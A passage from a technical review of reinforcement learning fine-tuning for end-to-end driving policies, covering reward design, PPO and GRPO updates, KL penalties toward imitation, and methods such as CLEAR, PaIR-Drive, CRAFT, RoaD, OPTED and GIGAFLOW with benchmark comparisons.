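| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

Reinforcement learning increased the number of times Qwen-Drive left the road from 26 to 111 with exact playback, but reduced it from 66 to 27 with the controller. Earlier playback runs suggest how this can happen. Most of the model's plans included slowing down, but the next plan usually raised the speed again before the car had slowed. Zhu and colleagues could not show which part of the motion the controller had to filter out to prevent the loss.

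No real car follows a plan exactly, so the results with a controller better indicate how the policy will drive on the road. But the experiment shows that a gain can depend on the particular controller used, so a team that replaces its controller should test the policy again.

The obvious remedy is to add the missing terms. *DriveReward* (2026) adds scores for following navigation commands and for legality to the NAVSIM score. But a policy can still give up one term to gain on another. When Zhu and colleagues rescored ReCogDrive's plans with the second version of the NAVSIM score, which counts both direction and lane-keeping, the score still rose by 0.019 after reinforcement learning. By contrast, with the red-light term in *DriveZero*, the nuPlan score fell, and the benefit appeared only in a separate count of violations.

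### Whether later rewards pass

The same arithmetic works for newer rewards. The table omits discounting and assumes that the car drives perfectly until any crash. The stationary car is in the middle of its lane, with a clear road ahead.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Standing still | Success | Crash rate accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL, 1 km route | 49 | 0 | 100 | crashing halfway scores higher than standing still |
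| DriveZero, 22-second rollout | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | one per 77 seconds of driving |
| NAVSIM score, 4-second plan | 0 | 0.58 | 1 | one per 8 seconds of driving |

*DriveZero* subtracts 1 point for a collision but can still give a car that never moves the full point for driving quality. Three successful rollouts and one crash average 1 point, the same as standing still. Time to collision and comfort make up 7/12 of the NAVSIM score, and a stationary car can get all of that.

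None of the three comes close to the risk that people accept. *DriveZero* and the NAVSIM score do at least rank standing still above crashing, unlike most of the rewards in the 2021 survey. The penalty-only rewards of Waymo and RAD overvalue standing still, scoring it at least as high as a good drive.

*DriveZero* deducts a base amount of 2 points, adjusted for speed, for leaving the road, compared with 1 for a collision. A car that swerves onto an empty verge to avoid a pedestrian may therefore receive a lower return than one that hits the pedestrian, although most people would consider the collision worse.

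Reward shaping also remains common. CaRL and *DriveZero* both reward keeping to the lane centre, and neither uses the form of shaping that is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Rewards often omit comfort as well. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications with this omission and call for a standard framework for validating rewards.

Descriptions have become more complete. *DriveZero* gives the discount factor, the step length, the events that end a rollout and most of the reward, but not the formulas for the six quality scores.

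A policy can drive much better than these thresholds suggest. The policy trained with *DriveZero*'s reward scores between 97 and 99 out of 100 on nuPlan's collision measure, because in most scenes it can avoid a crash without giving up much progress. The low penalty matters in the remaining scenes, where the car has to choose between waiting and taking a risk.

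## Updating the policy without losing what imitation taught it

Even a carefully checked reward leaves out much of what a policy learned from human drivers, such as how early to slow for a junction or how closely to follow a cyclist. An update that raises the return can also change these habits, causing policy drift, in which the policy scores better but drives less like a person. Keeping the policy close to the one learned by imitation limits drift, but it also preserves the mistakes that reinforcement learning should correct.

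Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much a simple reward can miss. They trained policies by self-play, giving 1 point for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Some policies were also penalised for departing from a policy trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. With or without this penalty, cars reached their destination safely in about 97 per cent of test scenes. Without it, they took 38 steps on average instead of 64 and caused three times as many collisions. Discounting encourages faster driving because, with γ = 0.99, arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68 points and arriving after 64 steps only 0.53.

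### One PPO update

Suppose a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. The imitation policy keeps its speed with a probability of 90 per cent, which earns −1, and brakes with a probability of 10 per cent, which earns 0. PPO updates the policy in four steps:

1. The current policy drives a batch of rollouts. The software records each state, the action taken and the probability that the policy gave it.
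2. A second network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each state, here 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 = −0.9. The advantage A is the actual return minus this estimate, so it is 0.9 for braking and −0.1 for keeping speed.
3. Training changes the policy's weights to raise the batch average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

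4. The critic trains on the observed returns, and the updated policy collects the next batch.

PPO limits ρ, an action's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose a policy brakes with a probability of 10 per cent and otherwise keeps its speed, and braking is the better action. With ε = 0.2, the samples of braking push its probability up to 12 per cent but no further. The samples of keeping speed push that action's probability down from 90 to 72 per cent, which would raise braking to 28 per cent, so the limit on any one action is not strict.

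PPO's clipping starts afresh from the current policy with every batch, so it slows the policy's movement away from imitation but does not stop it. If braking became 1.2 times as likely in each of ten updates, its probability would rise from 10 to 62 per cent.

### One GRPO update

GRPO needs no critic, because it compares several attempts from the same starting point:

1. The policy proposes a group of G actions or paths for one state.
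2. A simulator or formula gives each of them a reward r.
3. The advantage of attempt i is its distance from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. Training raises the same clipped objective as in PPO, usually minus a KL penalty.

Suppose three paths past a pedestrian are safe and score 1, while a fourth hits her and scores 0. The safe paths each have an advantage of 0.58, and the collision has an advantage of −1.73. If the scores were 0.91 three times and 0.90 once, the advantages would be the same, so a trivial difference would change the policy as strongly as a collision. *CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by setting a minimum for the standard deviation. If all the scores are equal, the policy learns nothing from the group.

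GRPO limits the ratio ρ as PPO does, and the KL penalty limits how far the whole set of action probabilities moves from a reference policy. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the previous version of the policy as the reference, so the penalty restrains each step but not the total distance from the imitation policy. Restraining the total distance requires using the imitation policy itself as the reference.

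### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single decision, a short calculation gives the policy that a KL penalty leads to. Let q(a) be the probability that the imitation policy gives to action a, p(a) the new policy's probability and r(a) the reward. With a penalty of strength β, training maximises

$$\sum_a p(a)\,r(a)-\beta\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_a p(a)=1$$

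Adding a multiplier μ for the constraint and setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

$$r(a)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}+1\Big)+\mu=0$$

Solving for p(a) gives q(a) times exp(r(a)/β), times a constant that is the same for every action. The probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes the constant:

$$p^*(a)=\frac{q(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'}q(a')\,e^{r(a')/\beta}}$$

The objective is strictly concave, so this is its only maximum. Chen and colleagues prove the same result with any fixed score in place of the reward. In a full rollout the score would be the advantage, which changes with the policy, so the formula describes the target of one update rather than the final policy.

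In the example, β = 0.5 gives keeping speed a weight of 0.9 × e⁻² = 0.122 and braking a weight of 0.1. The probability of braking rises to 0.1 / 0.222, or 45 per cent, so the car still keeps its speed more than half the time. With β = 0.1, the weight for keeping speed falls to 0.00004 and the policy brakes more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. This makes the size of the penalties important. If the penalty for keeping speed were 10 points instead of 1, braking would be almost certain even at β = 0.5. If it were 0.1 points, with the same β, braking would rise only from 10 to 12 per cent. A KL penalty can therefore correct dangerous errors and preserve harmless habits, provided that the reward separates the two clearly.

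The updated policy cannot take an action that the imitation policy never takes. If the imitation policy gives an action probability q(a) of zero, its probability under the updated policy, p*(a), is also zero, whatever the reward. Neural networks rarely give a probability of exactly zero, but an action with a probability of one in a million will hardly ever appear in the rollouts, so the policy has little chance to learn that it works.

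Some researchers reverse the penalty and average over the imitation policy's actions, using q log(q/p) instead of p log(p/q). The same kind of derivation then gives p(a) = βq(a) / (ν − r(a)) for every action that the imitation policy takes, where ν makes the probabilities add up to 1.

| β | Braking, penalty p log(p/q) | Braking, penalty q log(q/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 59% |
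| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 91% |

With β = 0.1, the reversed penalty leaves the probability of keeping speed at 9 per cent because it heavily penalises abandoning a common human action. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses it for this reason, to retain human-like driving and reduce reward hacking when a policy moves to another city. The reversed penalty also does not directly penalise new actions. If steering around the pedestrian had a reward of 0.5 and the imitation policy never did it, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 would give it a probability of 60 per cent rather than zero.

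### Four ways to stay close to imitation

| Method | What it restrains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed losses | Errors in recorded states | Drift in states that the recordings don't cover |
| KL penalty to the imitation policy | Action probabilities in the states the policy reaches | The imitation policy may itself be wrong there |
| Frozen layers | Which parts of the network can change | The remaining parts can still change every decision |
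| Corrections to a planned path | The plan from which the policy starts | Large corrections can override the plan |

BC-SAC and RAD continue imitation during reinforcement learning by combining the two losses. Lian and colleagues object that the two objectives can push the same network in opposite directions. For example, if the recorded driver kept her speed where the reward favours braking, the imitation and reinforcement learning updates partly cancel.

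Huang, Wu and Lv (2021), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving*, subtracted a KL penalty from the reward at every step. The critic's value estimates therefore include future penalties, so the policy learns to avoid situations where good driving would require a large departure from imitation. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, added the penalty directly to PPO's training loss, a method they call human-regularised PPO.

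In a 2026 experiment, Cornelisse and colleagues applied this method over 20 billion simulated steps, using the reversed form of the penalty with a weight of 0.075. They first trained imitation policies on different amounts of driving and froze them as references. Each new policy then started from random weights, so it had no human habits to preserve and had to learn them through the penalty. The table gives scores in log replay, measured as the share of scenes in which the car reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

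| Training | Score | Collisions the car caused | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 0.967 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Penalty, 10 minutes of human driving | 0.941 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Penalty, 30 minutes | 0.968 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Penalty, 30 hours | 0.976 | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The imitation policy trained on 30 minutes scored only 0.371, so the penalty did not limit the new policy to its reference's performance, though it did preserve some of the reference's driving habits. Adding the penalty raised the score on Waymo's measure of realism from 0.680 to 0.725 and reduced the average distance from the human's position along the direction of travel from 13.3 metres to 5.6. Of the collisions the policy caused, the share that were severe, meaning the car's speed changed by more than 15 mph, fell from 23 per cent to 2 per cent.

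However, a poor reference can make the policy worse. With one trained on 10 minutes of human driving, the score was lower than without any penalty, and every version with a penalty left the road more often than the one without. A large reference also takes a lot of computation, because it has to run throughout training. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a model trained on the full Waymo dataset, and Cornelisse and colleagues attribute its shorter training, 1 billion steps, largely to the computation needed to run that model.

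Freezing layers takes less compute. In *CRAFT*, Chen and colleagues trained only the parts that choose among candidates, such as the 512 fixed paths of the planner SparseDriveV2. The paths keep their human-like shapes, but training can still move all the probability to one of them. If the frozen vision layers fail to detect a cyclist, ranking the paths better will not correct that error.

### CLEAR: correcting the imitation policy's plan

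Shi and colleagues first trained CLEAR, a vision-language-action model, by imitation on about 3.1 million samples of expert driving in CARLA. They then froze its vision encoder and language model and trained a residual policy, a small network that adjusts the path the model plans.

The frozen model's plan gives a sideways position ŷ at each of four fixed distances ahead, and a target speed v̂. The residual policy receives this plan together with the model's internal features, and picks five corrections:

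$$y_i=\operatorname{clip}(\hat y_i+\Delta y_i),\quad i=1,\dots,4,\qquad v=\operatorname{clip}(\hat v+\Delta v)$$

If the frozen model plans to approach a stopped van at 10 metres per second, a speed correction of −4 slows the car to 6, and the sideways corrections can move its path around the van. A controller then turns the corrected plan into steering, throttle and braking. PPO trains the corrections with a reward of the same form as CaRL's.

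The clip function keeps the final position and speed within a fixed range. It does not limit the corrections, so a large correction can replace most of the plan. The training objective contains no imitation term and no KL penalty, so only the frozen layers and the original plan protect against drift.

Much of the work went into running enough simulators. Each copy of CARLA takes about 6 gigabytes of graphics memory and crashes often, so Shi and colleagues spread their 64 copies over 32 older graphics processors and kept the model on eight newer ones. The six-day run collected 100 million samples. The table shows results on longest6 v2 for the version built on InternVL3, a vision-language model with about a billion parameters.

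| Training | Driving score | Successful routes | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 18.4 | 0% | 21.2% |
| 10 million samples | 12.7 | 0% | 17.4% |
| 40 million samples | 25.3 | 13.9% | 32.8% |
| 100 million samples | 39.9 | 25.0% | 47.2% |
| 100 million samples, direct control | 33.9 | 19.4% | 39.2% |

The full run succeeded on nine of the 36 routes. An older version built on InternVL2 improved by a similar amount, from 13.1 to 37.4. These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a camera-based policy.

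After reinforcement learning on 10 million samples, the policy drove worse than the imitation policy, despite its frozen layers and inherited plan. Shi and colleagues blame the run's small batches, which were a sixteenth of the size used in the full run. But the two runs also used different numbers of samples, so either difference, or both, could be the cause.

The version in the last row tests how much correcting a plan helps. It used the same frozen model but replaced the path output with a new output for steering and acceleration, and it still gained 15.5 of the 21.5 points of improvement. The residual design added the other 6 points, or two more successful routes, which is encouraging but not conclusive without repeated training runs.

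On Bench2Drive, the fairest comparison is between SimLingo and the version of CLEAR with the same underlying network, InternVL2.

| Measure on Bench2Drive | SimLingo | CLEAR, same network |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| Successful routes | 67.3% | 68.2% |
| Giving way | 53.3% | 69.0% |
| Overtaking | 57.0% | 66.0% |
| Emergency braking | 88.3% | 83.4% |
| Traffic signs | 82.5% | 67.9% |
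| Comfort | 33.7 | 31.1 |

CLEAR's driving score is close to SimLingo's, but its skills differ. It gives way and overtakes more successfully, and handles traffic signs much less well. The reward penalises running red lights and stop signs, so a missing reward term does not explain the loss. The loss looks like drift, but SimLingo is a separately published model, so CLEAR's own imitation stage may already have been weaker on signs. The InternVL3 version scores 86.8, with a similar weakness on signs and even lower comfort, but the paper has no Bench2Drive result for that network after imitation alone.

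### PaIR-Drive: training two networks side by side

Lian and colleagues argue that the two-stage approach is itself flawed, because fine-tuning makes an imitation policy drift, sometimes to below its original performance, and because the starting policy limits how well the final policy can perform. Their system, PaIR-Drive, trains separate networks for imitation and reinforcement learning.

The imitation network learns to predict the human's path. The reinforcement learning network starts from the recorded human path and learns to shift its points to produce alternatives, such as driving further left or slowing down. GRPO trains the network on groups of 15 paths, which the NAVSIM simulator scores. When the system drives without a human path, the reinforcement learning network starts from the imitation network's path instead, and a learned reward model picks the best of the resulting alternatives.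 Because the reinforcement learning network trains only on human paths, Lian and colleagues could attach it to two different imitation planners without retraining it.

The table compares the methods on one of those planners, Transfuser. Extended comfort is an additional measure of smoothness in the second version of NAVSIM.

| Training | NAVSIM v1 score | Comfort, v1 | NAVSIM v2 score | Extended comfort, v2 |
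|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.0 | 100.0 | 79.7 | 87.7 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 87.9 | 100.0 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| PaIR-Drive | 89.7 | 93.1 | 86.6 | 74.2 |

These results do not support the claim about drift. Ordinary fine-tuning improved both overall scores and kept the driving as smooth as before, while PaIR-Drive made it noticeably rougher. The evidence for a ceiling is also weak. PaIR-Drive leads ordinary fine-tuning by 1.8 points on the first version of the test, but it has the advantage of using its reward model to choose among several paths.

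That advantage is considerable. When Lian and colleagues added only the reward model to DiffusionDrive, the other imitation planner, its score rose from 88.1 to 90.2. The complete system scored 91.2, or 94.0 when it could use the best of six attempts. Better selection could therefore account for between a third and two thirds of the gain. A fair test of the parallel design would compare it with a planner that was fine-tuned in the ordinary way and given the same reward model. CLEAR's driving score more than doubled after sequential fine-tuning, which is also evidence against a low ceiling for that method.

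PaIR-Drive provides stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can improve on its human examples. In scenes where the human drivers' paths scored below 80 on the second version of NAVSIM, it started from those paths and raised the average score from 50.0 to 60.8. Lane-keeping and obedience to traffic lights improved, but extended comfort fell from 56.6 to 49.3. These scores reflect the benchmark's definition of good driving, and because NAVSIM tests one plan at a time, they do not show whether the system stays on course over a long drive.

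### CRAFT: combining predicted and actual consequences

The pedestrian example assumed that the policy knows the reward for both actions, but a rollout reveals only the consequences of the action taken. A simple simulator can score the alternatives as well, as in *PerlAD*, but its predictions may be wrong. CRAFT uses both kinds of information:

1. The policy chooses one of its candidate paths, and a controller follows it in CARLA.
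2. A simpler simulator later tests every candidate from the same state for two seconds. It assumes that nearby vehicles briefly continue what they are doing and then slow down.
3. Training compares the candidates' scores within each group, as in GRPO, and makes the better ones more likely.
4. Collisions and traffic violations that actually happened in CARLA provide a further correction, with PPO's limit on updates and an extra cap on the influence of very bad events.
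5. KL penalties in both directions keep the policy near a "teacher", a slowly moving average of its own past weights that starts as the imitation policy.

Chen and colleagues justify the combination by splitting the true advantage of a path τ in state s into a predicted part Φ and a remaining error Δ:

$$A_{\text{true}}(s,\tau)=\Phi(s,\tau)+\Delta(s,\tau)$$

If Φ predicts the true advantage well, Δ varies less than the whole advantage and is easier to estimate from a limited number of rollouts. The split is exact, but CRAFT's training method is approximate because it never calculates Δ and instead uses the penalties for actual collisions and violations. CRAFT can therefore count a collision twice if the simple simulator had already predicted it.

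The moving teacher limits drift only temporarily, so drift can build up, but the policy can also move further from imitation than a fixed reference would allow. At each update, the teacher's new weights are an average of its old weights, counted at 99 per cent, and the current policy's, counted at 1 per cent. The imitation policy's weights make up 37 per cent of this average after 100 updates and less than 1 per cent after 500.

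The team tested three policies on a modified version of Bench2Drive that ends a scene at the first collision. Each cell gives the driving score, then the number of successful routes out of 220.

| Training | HiP-AD | MindDrive | SparseDriveV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.5 / 118 | 62.6 / 89 | 66.4 / 100 |
| PPO | 73.6 / 117 | 64.6 / 94 | 67.4 / 108 |
| GRPO | 75.3 / 123 | 65.1 / 95 | 68.4 / 106 |
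| CRAFT | 75.8 / 124 | 67.5 / 102 | 71.1 / 111 |

These scores are not comparable with CLEAR's, since HiP-AD scores 86.8 in the Bench2Drive results that Shi and colleagues list. In the table, CRAFT has the highest score for all three policies, but it leads GRPO by only one route on HiP-AD. The main results come from one random seed. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test for three other camera-based policies, the driving score had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.7. The leads of 2.3 points on MindDrive and 2.7 on SparseDriveV2 are larger than that, but repeated tests of a finished policy don't show how much results vary between training runs.

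In one pedestrian crossing scene, SparseDriveV2 originally gave most of its probability to accelerating through a left turn. PPO barely changed this, and GRPO made braking more likely, but only as the second choice. Training with CRAFT had the intended effect of making braking the most likely choice while leaving the original manoeuvre a smaller probability.

Some skills still declined. HiP-AD completed 40.0 per cent of merging tasks, down from 46.3, and SparseDriveV2 completed 40.0 per cent, down from 43.8, although MindDrive completed more than before. The improvement also transferred only partly to other routes. SparseDriveV2 gained 4.7 points on Bench2Drive but only 2.2 on longest6 v2, where its success rate did not change.

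The experiments don't show whether the teacher prevented worse losses. Chen and colleagues added the parts of CRAFT one at a time, starting with the teacher, but did not train the full system without it. On SparseDriveV2, the teacher alone left the driving score at 66.5, adding scored alternatives raised it to 68.4, and adding corrections from actual events raised it to 71.1. Training the full system with no teacher, with the moving teacher, and with a fixed imitation policy as the teacher would show how much each teacher prevents drift and how much it limits improvement.

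## Choosing between reinforcement learning and its alternatives

Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning requires a reward, a simulator and, for a camera-based policy, millions of rendered images. CLEAR needed 64 simulators and six days to reach a success rate of 25 per cent on its longest test routes. A team can avoid much of this work by improving the imitation stage, or by training the policy on examples that correct its own driving. A more radical option is to drop the human driving data and learn from a reward alone.

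### Better imitation

KE:SAI trained a camera-based policy with 68 million parameters in under a day on eight GPUs, using about 1,800 hours of public recordings. The policy receives the current front-camera image, the image from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the route. Including the speed can lead to the copycat problem. The target points provide another shortcut, because steering towards a point is easier than interpreting an image. A policy that relies on them follows them even off the road.

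The recipe holds back both inputs until the network can manage without them:

1. In pretraining, the network learns to find the road and other road users in the images.
2. In midtraining, it gains a planner and the car's speed, and learns to drive without target points.
3. In post-training, it receives target points while the image-processing layers stay frozen. The software hides each point with a probability of 91 per cent, so 0.91³, or 75 per cent, of the examples contain none.

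With the same amount of compute, this worked better than giving the planner target points from the start. KE:SAI also replaced ordinary regression with a diffusion planner, which can represent several possible paths. At a fork where half the drivers go left and half go right, regression tends to produce a path between the two roads.

With one set of weights, the policy roughly matches the best imitation-only policies on six benchmarks, and KE:SAI reports that it beats both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim. That would be evidence against reinforcement learning only if the Alpamayo models had gone through a full closed-loop stage. According to KE:SAI, NVIDIA has not released the training recipe for Alpamayo 1. *RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) lists that model, under its earlier name Alpamayo-R1, among those trained largely in open loop. Da Col and colleagues cite Alpamayo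 1.5 as an attempt at reinforcement learning in rebuilt streets. It is unclear from either description how much closed-loop training went into the weights KE:SAI tested.

The result therefore does not show what reinforcement learning would have added to either policy. KE:SAI's policy had also trained on about seven hours of AlpaSim's training scenes.

Improving imitation is still the sensible first step, because it needs neither a reward nor rollouts, and any later fine-tuning can start from the improved policy. A team can stop there if the policy recovers when it is displaced and its remaining failures come from gaps in the recordings.

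### Learning from the policy's own driving

If the car can't recover from small errors, it needs examples of how to do so. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a way to collect them, called DAgger, in the same paper that gives the quadratic bound on accumulating errors:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
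4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat.

In the notation of Da Col and colleagues, the aim is to find the policy parameters θ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_\theta}}\big[\ell\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o(s)),\,y^*(s)\big)\big]$$

where y* is the expert's answer, o(s) the observation and ℓ the imitation loss. Behaviour cloning averages the same loss over recorded states, whereas here d is the distribution of states that the policy itself reaches. If the car drifts 40 centimetres towards a parked van, the expert shows how to steer back from exactly there.

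A policy learns more from each rollout with DAgger than with reinforcement learning. In a 20-second scene with 40 decisions, DAgger's expert supplies 40 correct answers, whereas reinforcement learning gives one penalty for a crash. But it is hard to find an expert to label so many decisions, and Garcia-Cobo and colleagues consider repeated labelling by people impractical for driving.

**RoaD** uses the existing recording of a human driver as a guide. At each step in the simulator, the policy samples several paths, and the car follows the one closest to the human's. If the human passed a van with a metre to spare and the policy proposes clearances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 metres, the car takes the third path. If every proposal is too far from the recording, the software can blend the closest one with the human's path. The policy then trains on the resulting rollouts as if they were demonstrations,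 so RoaD needs no reward and no expert to query during training.

In AlpaSim, RoaD raised the driving score of a vision-language model by 41 per cent and reduced collisions by 54 per cent in scenes it had not trained on. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues also used a traffic simulation model to test how often rollouts need to be renewed. Realism rose from 0.7653 to 0.7664 when rollouts were collected once, and to 0.7673 when they were continually renewed. Collecting once gave about half of a very small gain, and it saves computation when every new rollout has to be rendered.

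The human's path is a good guide only while the situation resembles the recording. If the policy reaches a junction two seconds later than the human did, following the same path may put it in front of a car that the human avoided.

**OPTED** replaces the human expert with a privileged policy, the teacher. Da Col and colleagues train the teacher by PPO in a simulator that draws no images. Its reward at each step is

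$$r_t=\mathbb{1}_{\text{lane}}\,\Delta RC_t+w_g\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{goal}}-w_c\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{collision}}-w_o\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{off-road}}$$

where ΔRC is the share of the route completed in that step, each indicator 𝟙 is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the w's are weights. Progress counts only in a lane and in roughly the right direction. Collisions don't end the rollout, so the teacher also learns to recover from bad situations.

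The camera-based policy, or student, then drives in AlpaSim. At each state the student reaches, the software places the teacher in the same position in the fast simulator and lets it drive on. The teacher's path becomes the student's training target. The table compares methods on 441 held-out scenes.

| Model and further training | Driving score | Kilometres per infraction | At-fault collisions | Open-loop distance from human path |
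|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, none | 26.5% | 0.23 | 10.2% | 4.34 m |
| Behaviour cloning | 12.8% | 0.24 | 26.0% | 0.60 m |
| RoaD | 32.9% | 0.42 | 17.1% | 0.75 m |
| OPTED | 41.8% | 0.43 | 23.4% | 1.67 m |
| VaVAM, none | 3.9% | 0.08 | 18.6% | 6.78 m |
| Behaviour cloning | 25.2% | 0.18 | 12.8% | 4.43 m |
| RoaD | 30.7% | 0.22 | 11.0% | 4.92 m |
| OPTED | 37.1% | 0.25 | 13.5% | 6.20 m |

OPTED has the highest driving score for both models, but its lead over RoaD on VaVAM is not much larger than the variation between runs. TransFuser's at-fault collisions also more than doubled, possibly because the original model left the road or its route before it had much chance to hit anything. Models trained with RoaD caused fewer collisions than those trained with OPTED and drove about as far between infractions, so OPTED's higher scores probably come largely from more progress. A team that cares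 most about collisions could reasonably prefer RoaD.

Da Col and colleagues also compared OPTED with direct reinforcement learning on policies that receive object positions. OPTED reached the same closed-loop performance with about a thousandth of the simulator interactions, and stayed closer to human driving. If that ratio held for CLEAR, its six days of simulation would fall to about nine minutes. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds for camera-based policies of CLEAR's size, and OPTED's teacher still has to learn by reinforcement learning in the fast simulator.

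OPTED suits a team that has detailed maps and can write a good reward, but can't practically render millions of images. RoaD is the better choice if a good reward is hard to write and human recordings cover the situations that matter.

### Driving without human examples

OPTED's teacher needs no human actions to copy. The strongest case for leaving out human examples is GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. A network with six million parameters starts from random weights and controls every moving road user, up to 150 in each simulated world. The network trains on eight artificial maps with 136 kilometres of road, which the software randomly stretches, skews and mirrors.

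In self-play, a policy can overfit to the behavior of its own copies. GIGAFLOW counters this by giving each copy its own random reward weights for collisions, traffic lights, lane-keeping and comfort. The network receives the weights of the vehicle it controls but never those of the others, so it must learn to handle other vehicles without that information. After training, engineers can set the reward weights to make the policy drive cautiously.

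Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, spell out a similar reward for their own attempt at the method. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25 points, and hitting another vehicle at v metres per second gives

$$-C\,(1+0.1\,v)$$

with C drawn between 0 and 1 for each vehicle. At 10 metres per second, a driver with C = 0.8 loses 1.6 points and its drive ends. A driver with C = 0.1 loses only 0.2, less than the value of one waypoint, and carries on. The drivers did behave differently as a result. Pairs in which both had C below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of all pairs but 8 per cent of collisions.

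A full GIGAFLOW run covers 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on eight GPUs. At the quoted rate of less than $5 per million kilometres, a run costs less than $8,000.

GIGAFLOW and other planners trained without human examples perform well on nuPlan. The table gives scores on the same 1,118 scenes. All of these planners receive object positions and maps.

| Planner | Training | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
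|---|---|---|---|
| DriveRL | Reinforcement learning from scratch | 95.16 | 94.25 |
| TerraZero | Self-play from scratch | – | 94.19 |
| GIGAFLOW | Self-play from scratch | – | 93.80 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning from scratch | 93.87 | 93.12 |
| Plan-R1 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 88.98 | 87.69 |
| PlannerRFT | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 89.96 | 84.46 |
| Flow Planner | Imitation | 90.43 | 83.31 |
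| Recorded human path | – | 93.53 | 80.32 |

The four planners trained from scratch beat both two-stage planners by at least five points in reactive traffic. This seriously challenges the idea that reinforcement learning needs an imitation stage, at least for planners that don't have to interpret images. DriveRL, TerraZero and CaRL trained with the same rule-based traffic used in the test, which may explain part of their lead, but GIGAFLOW did not. The planners also differ in network size, reward and amount of training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of imitation.

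In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) extend self-play to real maps from Waymo and nuPlan. They randomly add construction zones, crashed vehicles, parked cars and jaywalking pedestrians, and hide the destination from 30 per cent of the vehicles so that the policy doesn't depend on it. They set the reward weights separately for each benchmark at test time, without retraining, which may partly explain the small lead over GIGAFLOW. Their simulator runs 2.8 million agent steps a second on eight GPUs, compared with a listed 530,000 for GIGAFLOW. However, GIGAFLOW reports 4.4 billion transitions an hour, or about 1.2 million a second, which would more than halve the advantage.

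Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents in traffic made up of copies of the same network. Their benchmark tests are more informative than that figure. On nuPlan, GIGAFLOW had 15 collisions, and in their own review they attribute all of them to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users.

Sisask and colleagues did not come close to these results. Their better policy scored 23 on CARLA's original longest6 benchmark, compared with 92 for GIGAFLOW. It had a tenth of the parameters and 57 years of simulated driving instead of 9,500, and GIGAFLOW had practised on variants of CARLA's maps. The low score is therefore weak evidence against self-play at full scale. The failures are more useful, because they show what collision avoidance alone doesn't teach:

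- The reward penalised crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the car's own side of the road. In about 16 per cent of the red-light violations that the team inspected, the policy drove around it through the oncoming lane.
- In 63 staged encounters between a main road and a side road, the cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59 per cent of the time. Hiding the line that required the other car to yield changed one outcome.
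- When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the policy stopped in 39 per cent of cases.

Each vehicle can cope with these habits because the others share them, but a human driver expects the car on the side road to wait. *SPACeR* identifies this divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play policies on the road.

A little human driving data can help, but variety in the maps may matter more for basic competence. With 100 maps, Cornelisse and colleagues raised the log-replay score from 0.598 to 0.722 by adding a penalty based on 30 minutes of human driving. With 1,000 maps and no human data, the score was 0.868. A team with good maps and a fast simulator might therefore train by self-play first, then add human data to teach conventions that it would otherwise have to write into the reward.

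### From DriveRL to a camera-based policy

A privileged self-play policy can't drive from camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes direct self-play from images as too computationally demanding for large models and uses a form of DAgger instead. *TerraTransfer* (2026) also starts with a policy trained in TerraZero. The Xiaomi system in *DriveZero* transfers the driving skill without rendering.

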